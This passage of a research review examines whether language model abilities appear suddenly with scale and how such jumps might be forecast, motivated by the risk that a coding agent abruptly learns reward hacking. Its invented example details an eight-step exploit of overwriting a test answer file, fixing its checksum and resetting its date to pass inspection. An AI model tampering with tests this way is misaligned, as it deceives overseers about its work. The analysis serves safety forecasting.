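An invented example shows how this can produce a jump. Suppose that a failed run scores 0% and a successful run scores 90%, and that the chance of success rises steadily over five model sizes. Two developers each train one model per size:

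| Model size | Chance of success | Average over many seeds | Developer A's runs | Developer B's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 27% | 0% | 90% |
| 3 | 50% | 45% | 0% | 90% |
| 4 | 70% | 63% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 81% | 90% | 90% |

Each developer sees the ability appear suddenly, but they disagree about the model size at which it appears. With these chances, about 57% of developers would see one clean jump from 0% to 90%. Another 41% would see the score rise and then fall back at least once. To see the steady rise in the third column, a developer would have to train many models at each size.

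The real data look much like this. On the counting task, scores jumped as model size increased with seed 93 but rose almost in a straight line with seed 205, even though the data and settings were the same. On addition, the most common score jumped at a certain size, but the share of runs scoring above 20% and the average score of those runs both rose gradually, except for an abrupt change between two and three layers.

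The runs still fell into two groups under a smooth metric. For each addition problem, the team took the model's highest loss on any single correct token, then averaged these losses over all problems. Averaging over every token would have hidden the failures, because mistakes are rare. Partial credit is therefore not much help here. More seeds would help, since one run gives only one sample at each size. At a size where 10% of runs succeed, ten runs have a 65% chance of including at least one success. That many runs is affordable for toy models, but a company is unlikely to train ten copies of its largest model.

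Models also needed a minimum size to succeed at all, which was smaller than the size at which a typical run succeeded. Single-layer models never solved counting problems longer than those in their training, at any width tested, although they were nearly perfect at the trained lengths. On addition problems, highly successful runs appeared suddenly once models had three layers, or two attention heads (the components that look up earlier tokens) per layer.

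The counting task may also explain some curves that fall before they rise, which the p^L formula can't produce. As the team widened the models, average accuracy dropped and later recovered. Accuracy among successful runs improved throughout, and the drop came entirely from a lower chance of success.

Toy arithmetic models are very different from commercial language models, so the team also tested Qwen2.5, a family of open models. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of the 0.5-billion-parameter model to random values, then continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 restarts per mixture. When MMLU made up 5% of the text, most restarts scored near 0%. At 10%, some scored near 0% and the others scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all scored around 25% or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored around 25% or better with the 10%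 mixture.

The two groups at 10% also appeared in the loss on MMLU answers, where a statistical test rejected a single cluster (p < 0.001). Loss on the training text had a single smooth peak, so a developer could not have used it to tell which kind of model a restart had produced. But a score near 0% on a four-option exam means that the model isn't giving valid answers. The groups differed mostly in whether the models had learned to answer in the right format, and restarting the last layer of a trained model is much less variable than training from scratch. It is still unknown how much large models vary between full training runs.

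A third experiment is closer to reward hacking. Small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit both the correct rule of English grammar and a shortcut that moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence. Of the 80 six-layer models, each trained with a different random seed, most followed the correct rule on new sentences where the two rules give different answers, but some followed the shortcut every time. Both rules score about 100% on ordinary test sentences, so a developer who relied on those sentences could change the seed, get a model that had learned the shortcut instead of the correct rule, and see no difference in the scores.

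### Thresholds for rare facts

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found abrupt changes that depend on how rare a fact is in the training text, in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They invented biographies giving each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, and mixed them into ordinary web text. They trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on this mixture and tested whether the models could recall the facts.

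Among models trained on the same mixture of biographies and other text, those below a certain size recalled almost none of the biographical facts, while somewhat larger ones recalled over 60%. Recall also jumped once biographies made up a large enough share of the text. A 410-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing when that share was 30%, and 80% of the facts when it was 40%. Below the threshold share, longer training barely helped, and a 70-million-parameter model still scored near zero after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

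Gu and colleagues mainly scored by exact match, but they report that the transitions also appear in validation loss, a smooth measure. They found a similar threshold in a simple reasoning task that involved calculating the slope of a line between two points.

Their explanation treats learning as a packing problem. A model has a limited capacity M for storing information, and training favours whatever use of that capacity reduces the total loss most. Let r be the share of biographies in the text and p the frequency of each fact within them. One unit of capacity spent on biographies reduces the total loss by rp. Web text is more varied, and the loss on it falls as a power law, C + AM^(−α), so each further unit spent on web text brings a smaller reduction. Biographies become worth storing only when

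$$rp > (1-r)\,A\,\alpha\,M^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

Below that capacity, the best use of the model is to store no biographies, even if it has room for all of them. Above it, all the additional capacity goes to biographies until the model has stored the whole set. The theory therefore predicts a flat stretch, then a steep ramp, then another flat stretch. If the set is small compared with the model's capacity, the ramp looks almost vertical on a logarithmic size axis.

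This leads to the odd prediction that deleting biographies can increase the number learned, because those that remain come up more often. Gu and colleagues found this effect with a set of 1.28 million biographies. Keeping a random 56% of them raised accuracy from near zero to about 40%, but keeping 62.5% left it near zero.

The threshold is sharp, but it changes regularly with model size. In their experiments, the minimum frequency at which a model learned a fact was inversely proportional to the model's size raised to the power 1.15, compared with a predicted exponent of 1.28. At the measured rate, a fact that is ten times rarer needs a model about seven times larger. Gu and colleagues warn that a developer who tested only small models on the rare facts would learn almost nothing from the results. They also expect the transition to be more gradual in real data, where facts differ in difficulty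 and frequency, though any single fact could still have its own threshold.

### Thousands of models and no sharp transition

The main evidence against jumps comes from an analysis by Sun and Wang (2025), as described by Berti and colleagues. It used two snapshots of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of mostly open models. One covered 1,186 models on six benchmarks, and the other covered 4,569 models on six harder ones. Sun and Wang fitted curves relating score to parameter count. The curves were continuous and often wavy, with no sharp transition on any of the twelve benchmarks. Gains became unpredictable beyond about 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and about 84 billion on the harder ones, and scores declined on three of the harder ones.

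Sun and Wang argue that the case for emergence rests on a few famous models. This is a fair complaint, and their large sample is a strength. But pooling different models can hide jumps that every one of them has. Suppose that ten model families each jump from 25% to 65% on some exam, each at a different size between 1 and 30 billion parameters. The average across families rises by only 4 points at each jump, and a curve fitted through all the models will look gradual.

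The leaderboard models differ from one another. *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs* (Sun, Wang and Søgaard, 2024), an earlier analysis of the smaller snapshot, counts 31 architectures. But 63% of the models were fine-tuned and 54% used the Llama architecture, so many were probably variants of a few originals and not independent evidence. The paper's statistical method fits smooth curves by design and allows for differences between architectures and training types. If it does so only by moving each group's curve up or down, it can't line up jumps that occur at different model sizes. Parameter count also ignores how much text each model was trained on, which Du and colleagues found to matter as much as size.

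The scoring is another reason to suspect that pooling hid sharp transitions. The leaderboard used all-or-nothing metrics such as accuracy, which on the sceptics' account should make smooth improvement look sudden, at least on mathematics problems with a single correct answer. No sharp transition appeared even on those problems, which is hard for either camp to explain unless averaging over unlike models blurred the curves.

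The older benchmarks may not be measuring much either. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fits curves to the same six and finds that all had saturated by the last period it covers, when more training computation brought little or no gain on any except MMLU. It attributes this to the benchmarks' age or to test questions leaking into the training data. Small models that had memorised the answers would score nearly as well as large ones, which would flatten any curve of score against size.

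Pooling can also create a flat stretch. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, separated easy questions from hard ones within the same benchmark. As models grew, scores on the hard questions fell and then recovered, while scores on the easy ones rose, dipped and rose again. For example, easy questions might go from 40% to 50%, 45% and 70% while hard ones go from 30% to 20%, 25% and 30%. With equal numbers of each, the overall score stays at 35% for the first three models and then jumps to 50%, even though scores on both groups were changing throughout.

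Sun and Wang's result is evidence against the idea that models acquire an ability at some universal number of parameters. It is much weaker evidence about whether a particular model family, trained in a particular way, will improve suddenly.

### Sudden changes inside the network

Some of the clearest jumps happen during training, while the size of the model stays fixed. One involves induction heads, pairs of attention heads that let a model continue a pattern from earlier in a passage. If "Judge" was followed by "Okafor" earlier, an induction head makes "Okafor" more likely the next time "Judge" appears. The first head in the pair records which token came before each token, and the second, in a later layer, uses that information to find and copy the continuation.

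*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) draws its main evidence from a 2022 study of 34 models by Olsson and colleagues. The study measured how much better a model predicts tokens late in a passage than early ones. In every model with more than one layer, this advantage rose abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, from less than 0.15 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) to about 0.4. In terms of probability, that is a rise from at most 1.16 times to about 1.5 times. The metric is smooth, so a scoring threshold can't have produced the jump. The rise coincided with the formation of induction heads. The heads that track the previous token formed first, so someone who knew to look for them would have had some warning.

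Grokking is a more extreme case. A small network memorizes its training examples perfectly but does badly on new ones for a long time, and then its accuracy on new examples rises sharply. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed the internal workings of a network that had grokked addition modulo 113, in which the total wraps around like the hours on a clock. They found that the network converted numbers into waves of a few frequencies and combined the waves using trigonometric identities.

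Once the researchers knew the method the network used, they could measure how far it had developed in saved copies of the network from earlier in training. They removed everything except the key frequencies from the network's output, and the resulting loss began to fall before ordinary test loss did. They also tried removing only the key frequencies. Loss on the training examples then rose steadily over the course of training, which meant that the network was relying less on memory and more on the general method. Both changes began while test accuracy was still poor, and the sudden improvement came later, as the network discarded its memorised answers.

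So the gradual change showed up in a measure of the network's internal structure but not in a smooth metric of its output. But Nanda and colleagues could build their measures only after studying a fully trained network that had the ability. For an exploit that no model has yet learned, developers would have no such network to study.

It is unclear how common grokking is in large language models, which usually see most of their training text only once. Du and colleagues suggest that a model could fully learn one pattern, such as addition, while still far from learning its training text as a whole. Berti and colleagues cite an experiment by Abramov and others that produced grokking on questions that require combining several real-world facts.

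### Does a jump need a mechanism?

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, think that arguing over benchmark curves misses the point. In physics and biology, a property is emergent when a system has reorganised so that a simpler description is enough to predict it. Engineers can predict the flow of water from its pressure and density without tracking molecules, whether or not anything abrupt has happened. They want researchers to identify a small set of internal variables that explain a language model's behaviour without the details of individual parameters.

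They list five conditions for emergence and say at least some should hold: reorganisation with scale, an abrupt transition, compressed internal representations, a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities, and use of the ability on different kinds of task. They apply a stricter standard to trained systems than to physical ones. Water freezes without being designed or trained to, but developers adjust every parameter of a language model to fit human text, so an impressive ability may just be something the training put there.

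Few reported abilities have been through this test. A model trained on moves in the board game Othello seemed to form an internal picture of the board, but later work suggested that the picture was a large collection of rules of thumb. Krakauer and colleagues see only weak evidence that the model used it to choose moves. Berti and colleagues apply a similar standard, asking whether an internal circuit tracks the ability and whether altering the circuit changes the behaviour. They say that most of the 137 abilities listed by Wei and colleagues have not been tested this way. Nanda and colleagues' arithmetic network comes much closer to meeting the standard.

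This is a sensible standard for a scientific claim about emergence, but it excludes some jumps that matter for safety. Krakauer and colleagues describe an internal program that works only once its last part is in place. Performance then jumps, but they would not call the jump emergent because nothing has reorganised. A multi-step exploit could become usable in the same way, and it could defeat a developer's tests whether or not it counts as emergent.

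### Which jumps survive

GPT-3's arithmetic remains the sceptics' best case, and no later study shows that the ability appeared suddenly. But smooth scoring does not remove the bend in exam scores at a certain loss, the split between successful and failed runs, the thresholds for rare facts, or the abrupt changes during training. Most of this evidence comes from small or artificial settings. The largest model in any of the controlled experiments had 32 billion parameters, and nobody has trained a large language model from scratch with enough seeds to see whether its abilities also split between successful and failed runs.

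In each of these cases, another quantity changed gradually before the jump: the pre-training loss, the share of seeds that succeed, the value of storing a rare fact, or the strength of an internal circuit. Pre-training loss is the easiest to monitor because every developer already records it. Measuring the share of successful seeds requires training many models, and tracking a circuit requires already knowing what it looks like.

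## Can a jump be predicted from weaker models?

A developer can forecast an ability only if the early part of its curve gives enough information about the rest, and neither a smooth curve nor a sharp one guarantees this.

Suppose an ability follows the sceptics' formula, so that the negative natural logarithm of its success rate shrinks by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in training computation. If that factor is 3 and the negative logarithm starts at 9, four models, each trained with ten times the computation of the last, succeed 0.01%, 5%, 37% and 72% of the time. This looks like a jump on an ordinary graph, but a developer who measured the first two scores accurately could calculate the other two, because a negative logarithm that falls from 9 to 3 will next fall to 1 and then to 1/3.

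Suppose that two abilities follow S-shaped curves, one levelling off at 30% and the other at 90%. Three small models might score 0.2%, 0.5% and 1.4% on the first ability, and 0.2%, 0.5% and 1.5% on the second. Although both curves are smooth, someone with only the small models could not tell which ability would level off three times as high as the other.

So a forecast needs a measurable signal in weak models and a reliable rule for extrapolating it to stronger ones. Researchers have looked for that signal in several places.

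### Sampling until something works

A model that succeeds 0.01% of the time will usually score zero on an ordinary test. To measure such low rates, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, use a procedure called PassUntil, in which the model generates random answers to the same question until r of them pass an automatic check. The estimated success rate is r/K, where K is the number of attempts. They set r to 1 or 2 and stop after about 100,000 attempts. Under the sceptics' formula, plotting log(−log(success rate)) against the logarithm of model size gives a straight line, which Hu, Liu and colleagues extend to predict a larger model's success rate.

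They fitted these lines to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and forecast the scores of a 2.4-billion-parameter model:

| Task | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), first training mixture | 5.99% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, second training mixture | 4.40% | 4.28% |
| Date Understanding | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.311% | 0.261% |

The first forecast was off by only 0.05% of the true value. The forecast for Emoji Movie, a standard example of an emergent ability, was 19% too high. In that task, the model names a film from a string of emoji. Training text grew in proportion to model size, so the largest model used only about 2.6 times as much computation as the next largest. All the scores were 6% or below, so the experiment didn't test whether the method can forecast a rise to a high score.

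PassUntil doesn't suit multiple-choice exams, where lucky guesses hide the small differences it is meant to detect. It also had problems on eight tasks that ask a model to follow unusual patterns in its prompt. On five of them, success rose faster than the straight line predicts, which Hu and colleagues call accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes failed in all 100,000 attempts, so there were too few points to judge.

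The need for several steps to reach an answer can't explain the acceleration. Hu and colleagues prove that if each step follows the formula, success on the whole chain improves more slowly than the formula predicts, because the hardest step increasingly limits it. They suggest instead that a model has several internal routes to an answer and that the best one determines its success. A route that is almost useless in small models but improves quickly would eventually overtake the others, and success would then rise faster. A two-route formula fits the data better, though they call their test of this idea superficial. If they are right, a clear trend in small models can come from a different route than the one that determines success in larger models.

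### Fine-tuning a weaker model

PassUntil needs at least a few successes. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, start with models that all perform at about chance and produce a signal by training them on examples of the task. This makes the ability appear at a higher pre-training loss, which means in weaker models, and more examples bring it forward further. They use that pattern to work backwards:

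1. Save copies of a small model at different stages of its training, when its pre-training loss is different.
2. Fine-tune the copies on various numbers of examples, D, and test them.
3. For each D, estimate the loss E at which scores leave the chance level.
4. Fit the curve below, then extend it down to the handful of examples that a user would put in a prompt.

$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

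The result is the loss at which an ordinary model should start to succeed without fine-tuning. They used copies of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model to forecast the loss at which the ability would appear in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. On all four benchmarks, the forecast was within 0.1 nats of the true loss.

They then left out the most heavily trained copies to see how early the method would still work. For the MMLU exam, it predicted the jump from models trained with 4.3 times less computation than the jump itself required. The figure was 3.9 for the GSM8K mathematics problems, 2.3 for a grammar test called CoLA and 1.9 for common-sense questions. Going from 62 to 540 billion parameters, as Google did with PaLM, multiplies computation almost ninefold even if the amount of text stays the same. An ability could therefore appear between two such models, with the smaller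 one too far from the jump for the method to predict it.

Snell and colleagues contrast their results with OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming scores, which used models trained with a thousandth of the computation. But OpenAI's smaller models could already solve some of the problems. It seems much harder to forecast when an ability will start than how it will grow afterwards.

Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that they could not check. Even the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 solves only 0.16% of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. Their method predicts that a model trained on the same data would start to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They warn that fine-tuning on one task may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

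### Comparing many public models

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the standard benchmark scores of 77 public models from 21 families rather than training their own. Three weighted combinations of those scores accounted for about 97% of the variation between models. The combination that accounts for the most variation is roughly a general average, and the other two mostly reflect reasoning and programming.

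Within a family, the general measure rises almost linearly with the logarithm of training computation, but some families gain more from the same computation than others. Ruan and colleagues therefore leave computation out when forecasting a new task and predict the score from the three measures, using a fitted S-shaped curve. Comparing models by what they can do avoids the blurring that comes from pooling unlike models by parameter count.

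Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to weaker models and tested them on stronger ones, using four tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the two language tasks, they fitted the curves to 47 models below a computation limit and tested them on 30 others. For the two arithmetic tasks, too many of the 47 already had nearly perfect scores, so they fitted the curves only to models trained with at most a quarter of that limit. The forecasts were close, and much better than forecasts from computation alone. The researchers published the fitted curves in May 2024, before many of the models later used to test them existed. The curves still worked for models released by September, including one with 405 billion parameters.

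With this many models, the supposed jumps look like steep but continuous curves. This is some of the best evidence that a sharp rise can be forecast. However, some of the weaker models scored slightly above chance, and the method would have little signal to extrapolate from on a task that every existing model fails. The evidence for agents is also limited. Ruan and colleagues correctly forecast GPT-4's scores on two agent benchmarks from weaker models, but each benchmark's test set contained only one or two models.

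### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

A model's test score can fall even as the model becomes steadily more likely to give the correct answer. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) attribute this to changes in the probability the model gives to the wrong answers.

A language model spreads its probability over every possible continuation of a text, and most continuations are not among the options. To grade a two-option question, the examiner compares only the probabilities of the correct option, c, and the wrong option, w:

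$$\text{share given to the correct option} = \frac{c}{c+w}$$

The model gets the question right if this share is above one half. In this invented example, the correct option becomes more likely at exactly the same rate on two questions:

| Model | c, both questions | w, question A | Result on A | w, question B | Result on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% | wrong (share 33%) | 0.5% | right (share 67%) |
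| 2 | 2% | 3% | wrong (40%) | 1.5% | right (57%) |
| 3 | 4% | 3.5% | right (53%) | 5% | wrong (44%) |
| 4 | 8% | 4% | right (67%) | 12% | wrong (40%) |

A developer who tracked only c would see the same smooth progress on both questions. To forecast the grades, the developer would also need to forecast w for each question.

Schaeffer and colleagues examined five model families on twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a science exam, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation for about 90% of the questions. When they divided the correct answer's probability by the total probability of the options, only 40% of the questions met that standard. Grading each answer as right or wrong weakened the relationship further. The Brier score, one of the sceptics' smooth metrics, did not restore the relationship, because the score also depends on the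 probabilities of the wrong options.

This finding qualifies the sceptics' case, and comes from a team with the same lead author as the sceptics' paper. A smooth metric can remove an apparent jump and still be a poor basis for a forecast. The probabilities of correct and wrong options usually rise together as models grow, so researchers might be able to forecast both. But for a given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones varies by several orders of magnitude.

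A coding agent's strategies compete in a similar way. A rising probability of tampering with the tests doesn't by itself show that the agent will come to prefer tampering, because the probability of an honest fix may be rising faster.

### How far forecasts reach now

The usual way to forecast a benchmark score has two stages. A developer fits one curve from training computation to loss and another from loss to accuracy, then reads the forecast off the two in turn. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, compared this with a direct fit:

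$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Here C is training computation, Q is accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores zero, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. This is the sceptics' formula with computation in place of model size. The direct fit was more accurate than the older two-stage method, which the paper attributes to errors in the first stage carrying over into the second.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, look for signs of later success in models that can't yet solve a task. They give the model a solution written by an expert and measure how well it predicts each next token. For example, they count how often the expert's next token is among the model's five most likely choices. A model that can't write the solution may still predict parts of it. They choose the measure that extrapolates best early in training,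 fit a curve to it, and use the curve to forecast the model's later accuracy.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, doubt that any single formula fits every task. They trained a small neural network on records from 144 training runs. The network uses the scores from the first 20% of a new run, and the probabilities the model being trained gives to individual tokens of ordinary text, to forecast the remaining scores.

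| Forecast | What it extends | Largest gap in computation | Average error (percentage points) | Error of older methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | Smaller models to larger ones | 6.7 times | 1.5 to 2 | 4.4 to 4.7 |
| Patel and colleagues | Early to late in one run | 18 times | 2.4 | 5.5 to 5.9 |
| Hu and colleagues (2026) | Early to late in one run | 5 times | 2.0 | 3.6 |

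Krajewski and colleagues made good forecasts. They predicted average accuracy on ARC Challenge to within 0.7 points, so a benchmark's average can be predictable even when results on individual questions are erratic. Their largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K.

But they left out every run that scored less than 5 points above chance, and found that forecasts became reliable only above an amount of computation that differed between tasks. Their formula therefore describes how an ability grows once it has appeared. The other two forecasts in the table follow a single training run, and Patel and colleagues say it is an open question whether the curves hold across model sizes. They tested these accuracy forecasts only on fairly simple multiple-choice benchmarks, not on hard reasoning or agent tasks.

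Forecasts can also go out of date. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* estimates a score limit for each level of computation that 98% of fine-tuned models should not exceed, then checks it against models released in the following months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of models within the limit stayed within 2 points of 98%, so up to 4% could exceed it, twice the intended share. In difficult mathematics, newer models kept pushing the limit up without using more computation. The check covered only levels of computation that earlier models had already reached, so it provides little evidence about larger models.

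Forecasts from tiny models would take the least compute. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that the scaling law for loss holds in models with as few as 4 million parameters, provided that researchers search thoroughly for good training settings. They saw no law when they tried 4 settings per model size, but when they tried 256, a law fitted to models of up to 34 million parameters accurately forecast the loss of one with 268 million. This is useful for designing models, but it forecasts only loss, and Lourie and colleagues warn that small errors compound as the curve extends further. They also cite their own 2025 finding that as few as 39% of benchmark tasks scale reliably.

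### Forecasting rare harmful outputs

A developer may also want to know what an existing model will do once millions of people use it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) keeps the model fixed and extrapolates to larger numbers of queries.

They start from the fact that a model's output is partly random. A query that usually gets a refusal may produce harmful instructions once in ten thousand attempts. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability. They measure it for a few hundred or a thousand queries and convert each probability p into a score:

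$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

Among the highest-scoring queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line. They fit that line to the top ten scores and extend it. If pₙ is the highest probability to expect among n queries, the line implies that

$$-\ln p_n \approx k\,n^{-\beta}$$

where k and β are positive constants. Suppose, for example, that the most effective of 100 queries works 6 times in a million and the most effective of 1,000 works 0.25% of the time. The corresponding values of −ln p are 12 and 6. If the pattern continues, the next two values are 3 and 1.5, which means that the most effective of 10,000 queries should work 5% of the time and the most effective of 100,000 about 22% of the time. A developer who ran each of the first 1,000 queries once would probably see no failure at all.

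Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using versions of Anthropic's Claude models. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all their combinations of sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. An underestimate would falsely reassure a developer, and the method gave one 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

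The developer of a coding agent could learn much more from the same approach than from a count of zero tampering in 200 attempts. The developer would estimate the probability of tampering on each task and extrapolate from the upper tail of those estimates. This would take a lot of computation, though. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specified text or keyword, which takes a single pass through the model. Tampering can take many forms and involve several steps, so the developer would probably have to run the agent on each task many times.

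The forecast also assumes that later queries resemble the test queries. That assumption would fail if people adapted their requests after each refusal, or if users gave the agent a different kind of work. The method does not forecast how the next model will behave, because it extrapolates only over queries to the current model.

### The target has to be known

All these methods require someone to specify the task or behaviour in advance. PassUntil needs an automatic check for success, fine-tuning needs examples to train on, and comparing public models requires a test to score them on. Patel and colleagues' method needs a written solution, and Jones and colleagues' method needs a rule for recognising the harmful output. A developer who has already thought of an exploit could supply these, perhaps by building a practice environment in which the exploit works.

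The neural network of Hu and colleagues (2026) comes closest to an exception. They withheld 13 of their 66 tasks while training it, and it still forecast scores on those tasks more accurately than the alternatives. But it can forecast a model's later scores on a new task only from early scores on that task, and nobody can collect those for an exploit that no one has described.

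## Why might an exploit come within reach all at once?

Developers can work out in general terms how an exploit might arrive suddenly, even without a description of a particular one. An invented example makes the possibilities easier to compare.

Suppose a coding agent can get a reward by fixing a bug, or get the same reward by completing eight steps: find the script that runs the tests, notice that the script compares results with a stored answer file, locate that file, get permission to write to it, work out its format, replace the answers with the output of the unfixed program, correct the checksum (a number that reveals changes to a file), and reset the file's date so that it passes a final inspection. If any step fails, the agent gets no reward. This example is invented, as are the success rates and rewards used with it below.

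### Eight steps that must all work

Let s be the agent's chance of getting each step right. If the steps are independent and the agent can't retry them, its chance of completing the exploit is

$$q = s^{8}$$

One possible reason is conjunction, where an exploit works only if several steps all succeed in the same attempt. The chance of success is then the sceptics' p^L, with p as the chance of completing each step and L as the number of steps instead of tokens.

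| Chance per step (s) | Chance of completing the exploit (q) | No success in 20 test attempts | At least one success in 1,000 training attempts | Average steps completed before the first mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 92% | 98% | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 6% | 30% | almost certain | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 43% | under 0.01% | almost certain | 5.1 |

At s = 0.5, a developer who tests twenty attempts at the exploit will probably see no success, while a training run with a thousand such attempts will probably include one. An agent may rarely try the exploit, but training runs are long. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 small reinforcement learning runs with over 19.3 million attempts in total, or about 59,000 per run. An agent that tried the exploit in 1% of 59,000 attempts would succeed about twice at s = 0.5. In *reward hacking indicators*, the research group EleutherAI similarly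 suggests that a run is unlikely to teach an exploit that is too rare to be expected even once in the whole run. It also warns that rates this low are hard to estimate.

The metric explanation fully covers this kind of jump. If the developer counts completed steps instead of completed exploits, the average rises from 1.0 to 2.2 to 5.1, and twenty attempts are enough to measure the increase. But someone has to write down the eight steps first.

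### What repeated sampling shows

If conjunction is a good description, models should occasionally succeed at many tasks that they seem unable to do. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) let models make up to 10,000 attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded.

| Model and task | Solved with one attempt | Solved with many attempts |
|---|---|---|
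| Gemma-2B, competitive programming | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M, competition mathematics | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, real software bugs | 15.9% | 56% (250) |
| All eight Pythia models, competitive programming | 0% | 0% (10,000) |

The software bugs are the closest match to the invented exploit, because each attempt was a complete series of actions by an agent with tools. The mathematics result is weaker evidence that a very low score can hide a real ability, because only the final answer had to be right, and a model with 10,000 tries will hit some answers by luck. A working program is much harder to write by luck, so the first row is better evidence.

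The last row shows the limit of this argument. The Pythia models solved nothing, even though the largest had 12 billion parameters, six times as many as Gemma-2B. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models' training text contained too little code. If one necessary step has almost no chance of working, more attempts at the whole exploit won't help.

Brown and colleagues also found that models from the same family had similar curves of problems solved against attempts, shifted sideways when attempts were plotted on a logarithmic axis. One attempt by a larger model was roughly equivalent to a fixed number of attempts by a smaller one. A developer could therefore get some idea of what a larger model will do in one attempt by giving a smaller model from the same family many attempts.

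Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that, on individual problems, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, as expected. This gives conjunction little support because the attempts are independent by design: the same model starts afresh each time. The result doesn't show whether the steps within an attempt are independent too.

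Averages over many problems approached complete success much more slowly, along a power law, because a few problems had extremely low success rates and stayed unsolved long after the rest.

An exploit's success rate may vary between tasks in the same way. Suppose that the eight-step exploit works in 0.4% of attempts on average. It might work 0.4% of the time on every task, or every time on one task in 250. A developer who made one attempt on each of a million tasks would see about the same number of successes in both cases. With a thousand attempts per task, the exploit would turn up on 98% of tasks in the first case and only 0.4% in the second. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows more generally that n attempts per problem reveal only n facts about how difficulty is spread, however many problems there are, so any forecast for more than n attempts has to rely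 on assumptions about the rest.

### Steps that depend on one another

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that once a language model has made errors in a long task, it becomes more likely to make others. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), this effect doesn't depend on model size, but it disappears when models reason in writing before they act.

A developer can underestimate an exploit's success rate by calculating it from the agent's average accuracy per step, if one mistake makes later mistakes more likely. Suppose an exploit takes eight steps, and the agent gets each step right 90% of the time if it has made no mistakes so far, and 50% of the time after a mistake. Its average accuracy is about 78%, which would imply a success rate of 0.78^8, or about 14%. But the exploit succeeds only if every step is right, so the true rate is 0.9^8, or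 about 43%.

Retries matter even more. If the agent can tell when a step has failed and try it once more, a 50% chance per step becomes 75%, and the chance of completing the exploit rises from 0.4% to 10%. With two retries it is 34%. An engineer could cause that rise by changing only the software around the model. Newer agents are also much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them, according to a comparison of failed runs in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Retries help less when they fail for a shared reason. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that correlated attempts solve fewer problems than independent ones with the same success rate. For example, an agent that doesn't understand the format of the answer file will probably fail at that step every time.

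Results from whole tasks also suggest that s⁸ is too low for long chains. Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long a person would need. Success then falls exponentially with length, as in s⁸, and the tasks that an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found them to be four to six times shorter. Ord has since accepted that the rate of failure isn't constant, and uses the curve

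$$\text{success}(t) = \exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{t}{\lambda}\right)^{\kappa}\right]$$

where t is the length of the task and λ sets the scale. The original proposal corresponds to κ = 1, while a lower κ means that failure becomes less likely as the task goes on. The measured gap of four to six times implies a κ between about 0.63 and 0.82. With κ = 0.7, an agent that completes one step half the time completes eight steps 5% of the time, instead of 0.4%.

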